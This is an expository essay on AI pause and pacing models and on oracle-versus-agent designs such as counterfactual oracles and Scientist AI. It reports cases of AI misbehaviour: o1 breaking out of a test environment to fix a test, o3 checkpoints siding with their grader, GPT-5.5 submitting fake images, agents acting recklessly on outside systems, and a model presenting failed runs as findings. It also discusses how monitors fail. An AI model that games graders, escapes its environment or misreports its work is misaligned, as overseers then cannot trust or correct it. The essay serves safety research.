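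Growing safety knowledge may not be enough to justify slowing down either. In the companion paper, Gan describes a case in which every model is equally dangerous and moving between them carries no danger. Safety knowledge still accumulates, but slower development only adds exposure to danger, because the knowledge would have come just as fast with a stronger model in use. The argument for slowing down therefore also depends on most of the danger lying ahead, in later models or in the steps towards them.

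In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, separates these elements differently. He lists three "security factors": progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. Slowing down uses the third. A lab that slows down but learns nothing about making systems safe or evaluating their risk ends up in the position Gan describes.

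People who favour slowing down also disagree about when to do it. Lifland and colleagues most want time late in the takeoff, when AI can help with the safety work. In Gan's baseline, an extra month helps most at the start, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. When Gan instead assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time for a twelve-month pause moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then only lowers the probability of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27, though. Since a late pause quickly becomes harmful in the baseline, pausing somewhat too early looks less harmful than pausing too late.

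### What happens when a pause ends

Chip factories keep running during a pause on AI development, so when work resumes, labs may have much more computing power and take several steps at once. Lifland and colleagues worry about this mainly with international agreements, because an agreement could leave so much computing power unused that its collapse would lead to a very fast takeoff. Leicht also thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position.

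In Gan's model, the same catch-up reduces risk. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year at the start resumes with four times as much. It then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, though under the same assumption a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability.

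This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether a lab takes it in a week or a year. That seems doubtful, because a lab in a hurry may skip tests or miss signs of trouble, which is also why people fear a fast takeoff. If hurried steps are more dangerous, catching up after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

### More actors and other risks

A slower takeoff also gives others time to catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind in raw capability but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms and would slow too. The United States could therefore slow down without Chinese cooperation for about a year before losing its lead. More time at a given capability level also gives criminals and small states longer to obtain similar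 systems. Gan's model omits this danger because it covers only loss of control.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for haste because people keep dying of other causes during any delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may get a more skilful surgeon by waiting, but the disease could kill them first.

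In the simplest version, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if x is below about 97 percent.

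Bostrom then assumes that safety work lowers the risk over time and asks how long to wait before launching. The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes the risk small and very slow progress makes waiting of little use. In most cases the best delay is a few years at most. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 32 percent.

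That last figure shows how far this standard is from one that gives priority to avoiding extinction. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Citing a result from 2003, he notes that if future generations are included, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The consideration against waiting is then existential risk from other causes rather than ordinary deaths. If other causes carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

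For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The paper does not favour a fast takeoff as such, since the last stretch would be slower. Bostrom adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Pacing proposals

Pacing means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can catch up. In the September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each frontier lab, joint limits on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

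Two months later, while still rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

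The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay these measures would cause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

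| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Postponing the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. His figures are medians of wide distributions, and the two estimates only weakly support each other because both come from the same model.

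Gould and Bostock point out that none of this approaches the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gan's scenario, a four-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 63 percent. Waiting periods would spread their delay over the whole takeoff, and delay in the late months is worth less unless AI has by then made safety research much more productive. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

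In August, Lifland and colleagues had set out four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with companies spending all their computing power on serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for published safety research (perhaps 25 percent);
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
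- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 percent a month.

They considered the cap the best of these in principle, because it would slow companies only when doing so reduces risk and would reward safer designs. They also called the cap enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In Gan's model, such a cap could be hard to keep. Before any safety work, the final model's state hazard in the scenario is about 57 times Gan's version of the cap. Reducing it that much would take at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety research. A lab has 30 months if a year's delay is added to the 18-month takeoff. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the cap and that 30-month deadline.

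Gan finds one policy that succeeds when productivity is 69 percent. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it and safety research gets the rest. Under this policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

### Objections to pacing by safety cases

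In a safety case, a company argues that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and it has to halt development if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against relying on this method for now, partly because it reacts too late. It is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A safety case for a particular model also does not stop thieves from stealing a lab's algorithms and building a dangerous model themselves.

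Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Companies would probably carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Regulators could also favour some companies without anyone being able to prove it, or delay development so long that an adversary gets ahead.

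These objections also make the 40 percent figure less credible, because it depends on a safety-case regime that works. Lifland and colleagues had already warned in August that a poor regime might displace measures that are harder to game.

As a stopgap, Westover would either bar labs from using any model less than six months old for AI research or limit the computing power used for that research, perhaps to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026 or to nothing. Auditors could check such limits without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But the limits would also slow labs down when there was no danger. Lifland and colleagues expect that limiting labs to a fixed share of computing power would gain most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability. They consider this a drawback, although in Gan's baseline those months are the most valuable.

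## What an oracle is and why it might be safer than an agent

Pacing gives people more time to make dangerous systems safe. Developers could also build systems that are less dangerous to begin with. One long-standing candidate is the oracle, an AI system built only to answer questions, with no other way of acting on the world.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes four types of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts independently in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-term goals. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals. If a government wanted to stop an epidemic, an oracle would describe a vaccine, while a genie would manufacture it on command and then stop. A sovereign would run the whole campaign and decide for itself what to do next.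 A tool might calculate how well candidate molecules bind to the virus.

The types overlap. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that an oracle can be a tool or an agent whose only actions are its answers. Bostrom thinks each type could more or less do the work of the others, since people can carry out a plan that an oracle describes. *Oracle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, classes oracles as a subtype of genie.

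LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three pillars of agency: the actions available to a system, its tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. An oracle has very few actions available. A pure predictor, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true, should also have no preference about which of them come true.

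A chatbot that can only write text is an oracle by these definitions. It is not a pure predictor, because its developers trained it to give answers that people like. Once it can send email or operate a website, it is no longer an oracle.

A chatbot that writes code is harder to classify. It is an oracle if a programmer reads its code and decides whether to run it, but part of an agent if another program runs the code automatically. Many real cases fall in between, such as when a programmer approves a thousand lines of code without reading them.

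A forecaster that publishes one number a day may affect the world more than most agents do if traders buy and sell on its forecasts, even though it looks like a pure oracle.

### Why an oracle might be safer

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The argument that it is safer has three premises: an oracle takes no actions, it has no lasting goals, and a human decides whether to act on each answer.

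Because an oracle cannot take actions, it cannot move money, copy itself or resist shutdown, so it cannot carry out many steps of the usual loss-of-control scenario. This depends on confinement, the barriers that allow a system to influence the outside world only through its answers. Even perfect confinement does not make those answers safe.

The premise about goals matters because a system that doesn't favour any particular future has no reason to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering hard questions takes powerful optimisation. The system has to choose what to think about, which information to gather and which of countless possible answers to give, so in that sense it needs goals even if nobody gave it any.

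The objection shows that an oracle must direct its own thinking, but not that it must care what happens afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess engine, which favours winning over losing, and a classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities, which favours no outcome. The harder problem is that training can produce goals nobody chose. A model that has learned to continue human text may imitate people who want things, and a model trained on approval may learn to seek approval. An oracle restricted to giving answers may therefore still have lasting goals, depending on how its developers trained it.

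A human who receives an oracle's answer can reject it, test it or ask for a second opinion before acting on it. This protects people only if the human can judge the answer and has time to do so.

### How answers alone can do harm

An oracle might persuade people to do things they would otherwise refuse to do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) see a weak version of this in news aggregators that keep showing readers stories that confirm their opinions. A far more capable oracle could shape its answers to get its users to give it more control.

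Some answers are too complicated to check. An oracle asked for a new kind of power station might return ten thousand pages of drawings. If engineers build the station without understanding the design, they have in effect let the oracle act. They could first ask for a summary of the consequences, but *Superintelligence 15* points out that the system has to choose which details to mention, and if it misunderstands what people value, it won't know which ones would alarm them.

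People can misuse an oracle even if it has no faults. A truthful answer about how to make a weapon is dangerous if the questioner wants to use one, and a reliable oracle would make a dictator more effective. Whether developers release their models openly partly determines how many people can ask such questions.

Forecasts can also change what they forecast. This can happen with a truthful system and well-meaning users, and ordinary training can make it worse.

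### The bank that fails because of a forecast

A forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and nervous depositors react to it. The bank's actual chance of failing is then

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

An accurate forecast has to equal the chance that results from publishing it, which makes it a fixed point. If publishing a forecast of p makes the chance 0.1 + 0.8p, the fixed point is p = 0.5.

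Developers might train the forecaster to minimise its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption that, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, a paper on scoring rules had already stated in 1956. For the bank, the expected squared error is

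q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Published forecast p | Actual chance of failure q | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast has the highest expected error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each off by ten percentage points, but they have the lowest expected error because they make the outcome easier to predict. Training an oracle to minimize this error therefore rewards inaccurate forecasts that influence events.

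The score also includes no reward for the bank's survival. If the bank were slightly weaker, so that q = 0.12 + 0.8p, a forecast of 0 would have an expected error of 0.12 and a forecast of 1 would have an expected error of 0.08. The forecast of 1 would then score best, even though making it would raise the bank's chance of failing to 92 percent.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it for yes-or-no questions.

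For such questions, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a forecast has limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. For the bank, one such rule gives a reward of e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p), where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and K is a constant. The forecast with the highest expected reward is then 0.5 + 4/K, which is 0.51 when K = 400. But with K = 400, e^(Kp) varies by more than 170 orders of magnitude between a forecast of 0 and a forecast of 1, which would make the rule very hard to use in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can give this guarantee if there are more than two possible outcomes, such as failure, rescue and survival.

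The incentive to steer depends on how developers use the data as well as on the score. It arises when training compares forecasts by the results of publishing them. Developers could instead publish a forecast, record what happens, and fit the next forecast to that record as though publication had not affected it. Starting from 0, the forecasts for the bank would then be 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, approaching the fixed point at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise found that standards that judge a forecast against the outcomes it has already produced favour fixed points.

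### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs for the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would manipulate its users if this increased its reward.

The counterfactual oracle gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Normally, the system answers and shuts down without a reward before its users see the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. It still has a reason to be accurate, because any answer might be one of the hidden ones.

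Such an oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing when no forecast is published, the oracle reports 10 percent. Publishing this raises the chance to 18 percent, so the forecast is slightly too low, but the oracle has no incentive to report 100 percent and start a run on the bank.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of its original value plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. Even with perfect training, every published prediction would be too low by 30 percent of the company's original profit.

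An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer can be useful for warnings, because a forecast of how bad an epidemic would get without the warning gives people a reason to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an actual answer.

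In the original design, the oracle learns only from erasures. If these happen once in a hundred questions, ten thousand questions provide a hundred training examples. An automated system also has to be able to judge the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment during an erasure. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's answer would then take into account the effects of people reading the second one's.

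A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe, such as yes and no. This leaves little room for persuasion or instructions that nobody can check. People read every answer, so the oracle can learn from all of them, and the answers don't have to be scored automatically. For example, the oracle could recommend a research project from a list. The funder would pay for that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

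The main drawback is limited information. Choosing among 1,024 designs takes ten bits, ten times as many as a yes-or-no answer. Users might split the choice into two five-bit answers, but these can be dangerous in combination even if each is safe alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore allow this only if users can verify the first half before asking for the second.

The design also does not solve the bank's problem. If depositors treat "yes, it will fail" as a forecast of 1, the answer raises the chance of failure to 90 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking a low-bandwidth oracle any question where giving an unlikely answer can make that answer likely.

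### Scientist AI

Both designs are meant to make an oracle's goals harmless, since those goals may be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training a system that doesn't develop such goals. This "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. People could use it to do scientific research, check the actions of agents and study how to build safer superintelligence.

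*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail, starting with the training data. If a web page says that the Earth is flat, the data record that a certain person wrote this at a certain time, without recording whether the claim is true. A thousand such pages teach the Predictor, the central model, about the people who write them. In the same way, it is supposed to explain human scheming without learning to imitate it.

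Developers then train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers, a property that LawZero calls consequence invariance. They also must not choose between two versions by checking which one forecasts better after release. This rules out the comparison that made 0 and 1 the best forecasts for the bank. A second model, the Explainer, suggests explanations, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is.

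The Predictor still has to deal with forecasts that influence events. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle does. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely the event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q. For the bank, the correct replies would be 0.1 + 0.8q, and ordinary code could then pick out 0.5. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. Records of past events show only what followed the published forecast, not what would have followed a different one.

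An accurate forecast can also be harmful. Publishing a forecast of 50 percent raises the bank's chance of failing from 10 to 50 percent. Scientist AI therefore includes a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without releasing the answer, and if the difference exceeds a threshold, the system gives no answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The estimated chance that answering would lead to harm is 30 percent, so the guardrail withholds the answer. Withholding an answer can do harm too, since depositors might take a refusal to discuss their bank as bad news.

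### How strong the safety case is

The main result of the 2026 paper is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

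They expect R to be tiny because a Predictor would have to understate danger on many questions in a coordinated way to cause serious harm. If it had to make twenty particular errors, each with an independent chance of one half, R would be about one in a million. But errors within one network may not be independent, since one learned habit of understating a danger could produce all twenty. They argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so any tendency towards dangerous Predictors would be accidental. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system, so the theorem shows only what would have to be true for the design to be safe.

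Bengio and colleagues concede that a goal-directed process might still form inside the network and give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process would either show up in those explanations or have to sustain a pattern of the rare kind of errors counted in R. The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that developers build on top of a Predictor. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, both an honest Predictor and the guardrail may miss it.

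LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven ordinary models already have one property that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. For example, a model's estimate of the chance that a machine will break down should equal the average of its estimates of that chance given each possible fault, weighted by how likely it thinks each fault is. Potash asked the models for the overall estimate and its components in separate conversations and compared them.

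The forecasts of the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, differed from their own components by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. Every model's less consistent forecasts tended to be less accurate, so users could spot some unreliable forecasts without knowing the right answers. The test cannot detect a system that misleads people consistently, and the forecasts could not affect the answers to the questions it used.

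## Whether oracles can replace agents in practice

An oracle lowers existential risk only if people use it for work they would otherwise give to an agent. Researchers have disagreed about this since at least 2012. That year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would have to be an agent.

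### The 2012 debate about tool AI

Karnofsky called the alternative "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), which reprints the argument, says such software first works out which action would score best on some measure, given the data it has. A tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these two steps in most or all modern software, and could therefore always choose the summary. If a tool lacked data, it could list what was missing for people to collect.

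In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that having an AI "just make suggestions" leaves the hard parts of the design unsolved, though he did not claim that agents were safer. A system that only makes suggestions must still work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of plans, search among too many plans to check them all, and explain the one it picks. The user may be unable to follow the explanation. A chess computer, for example, chooses a pawn move by searching billions of sequences of moves, and a doctor who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein may have to take it on trust.

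Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers usually leave people out because human input costs too much or adds too little.

Later developments partly support both of them. Chatbots became useful across many fields while doing little except answering questions, much as Karnofsky expected. But he also expected people to be able to see how a tool reached its conclusions, and researchers only partly understand how today's neural networks reach theirs.

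### Why agents are worth more

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a broader case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern claims that agents are more economically useful, and that systems which choose their own actions learn better and so become more intelligent.

The economic claim rests partly on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system works on a job for 54 minutes and a person then reviews the result for six. Dropping the review would make the job only 1.1 times as fast. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes about six and a half minutes, nearly all of it review, and dropping the review would make it about twelve times as fast. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as AI improves.

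People may also stop improving on an oracle's advice. Gwern describes how strong human players once improved on chess programs by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games between these teams of humans and programs.

The Remote Labor Index measures how far agents can replace people in paid work. Agents attempt whole projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents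 can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

Some of the rise may come from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the mid-2026 tests paired newer models with stronger supporting programs, in which one agent did the work and another inspected it like a demanding client and sent it back for correction.

These results support Gwern's economic claim only indirectly. The index compares agents with freelancers, not with freelancers who consult an oracle, and it leaves out projects that require contact with the client. Even Claude Fable 5 failed on most of the projects, so a sensible customer would still have a person check the work.

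*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an idea of when people stop checking a model's work. Epoch AI graded models on its own office tasks. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. It had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work.

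Reviewing work can also cost more than producing it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, at one of its settings, cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept. A programmer paid $60 an hour costs more than that after seven minutes of reviewing. But the model's best score was 49.1 percent, so a company that skipped the review would accept about as many bad changes as good ones.

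### Whether acting improves learning

Gwern argues that, with enough training, the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. The agent will often do better, because a system that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. A system that chooses each test can halve the range every time and needs ten tests. A system that learns from records of tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand. Some problems can't be solved unless the system chooses its own tests. A collection of random robot-arm movements, for instance, may not contain any successful grips to learn from.

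The history of language models fits this claim less well than Gwern might have expected in 2016. The models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing any of it. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at coding and mathematics. AlphaGo, the Go program Gwern used as an example, also learned first from records of human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

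However, AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer. Many of Gwern's other examples of "actions" are also harmless, such as choosing which part of an image to examine. In the materials example, the system could propose each test and a person could run it, which would require ten approvals. A system can therefore learn by acting without being free to act in the outside world, and developers could train a model this way and then let it only answer questions.

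The harder problem is that this training may give the model the goal of pleasing its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The study covers only one run of one model, and safety training might have weakened the effect. But if reinforcement learning does teach a model this goal, limiting the model to answering questions afterwards does not remove it.

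*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that training AI to be effective makes it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. One case can't establish a trend, but the study of o3 also supports the argument.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. Suppose a user wants to repair a fault in some software. The program repeats four steps:

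1. It sends the model the goal, a list of permitted commands and a record of everything done so far.
2. It asks which command should come next.
3. It runs the command in the model's answer.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 1, unless the answer was that the job is finished.

A program can make an oracle act as an agent by executing its answers, even though the model itself still only answers questions. Karnofsky wanted the software to summarize its answers for a person instead. The separation between answering and acting, which he found reassuring, makes it easy to replace that summary with execution. Programmers connected a language model to a command line within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in 2020.

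An oracle might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the most efficient plan, the AI itself is often the most capable resource available, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

A rule that required developers to build only oracles would therefore also have to cover how people use the model. It could forbid users to run a model's answers automatically, but a company that serves a model over the internet would struggle to tell whether a request for the next command came from a program or a person. If users ran the model on their own computers, nobody could monitor them. The rule could also require a person to approve every command, but approving 300 commands at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and many people would soon approve commands without reading them.

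Regulators could instead restrict training on long sequences of actions. A model without this training makes a poor agent because its errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes 90 percent of such jobs. The restriction could keep an oracle too unreliable to work as an agent, but only until general improvements in answering made each step reliable enough.

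### Limited services, checks and restrictions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that instead of one AI with broad goals, companies would offer many AI services. Each would perform a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Drexler expected these narrow systems to win economically despite the advantages of agency. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking for granted that the danger from agents is an important concern.

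The strongest models of 2026 are general, contrary to Drexler's forecast, but people often give them bounded jobs. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that each agent in the mid-2026 Remote Labor Index tests had 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. Such limits reduce the time an agent has to pursue a plan of its own but do not control what it does in that time. Anthropic found in 2026 that its agents had acted recklessly on real outside systems during security tests.

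Developers could also keep agents and use oracles to check them. LawZero proposes using an oracle as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions as well as harmful answers. This preserves most of the agent's speed because no person has to approve routine steps.

Much depends on the error rates of the check that screens agents' actions. Suppose agents at a company take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A check that catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions lets one through each day. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day alongside 99 real ones. People would have to review all of these alarms or ignore most of them.

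The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason to doubt that an oracle could judge an agent's work well. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI ones, 新智元 reports, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. Mazeika and colleagues had already called the evaluation "a highly agentic task". An oracle that sees only an agent's report may therefore miss the deception, while a checker that can open files and run software is partly an agent itself. These error rates don't carry over directly to judging whether one command is dangerous, which may be easier than judging a week's design work.

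Karnofsky hoped that a tool could help people work out how to make agents safe. Oracles can already suggest explanations and criticise proofs, but people would have to run the experiments and spot the mistakes. In tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra set a limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22 percent of runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A safety researcher who trusted such a report could gain false confidence.

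Some people would restrict development to tools. Karnofsky thought security measures were the remedy if programmers were tempted to release agents to gain power. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning or restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but expects people to build agents anyway. It also warns that if planning tools become excellent before agents arrive, the first capable agents could use all that planning ability at once. The essay therefore raises the possibility of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, which would make sense only if early agents were weak enough for people to survive their failures.

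### When only some developers switch

Suppose that a share s of N developers build oracles and the rest build agents. Over some period, each developer of agents adds a to the cumulative hazard H, and each developer of oracles adds a smaller amount b. Then

H = N × [(1 − s) × a + s × b]

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), as before. The following table uses ten developers, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.005. These numbers are only for illustration.

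| Case | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All ten build agents | 0.5 | 39% |
| Five switch to oracles | 0.275 | 24% |
| Nine switch | 0.095 | 9% |
| All ten switch | 0.05 | 5% |
| Five switch, and their oracles halve the hazard from the other five's agents | 0.15 | 14% |
| Five switch, and the hazard from each of the other five doubles | 0.525 | 41% |

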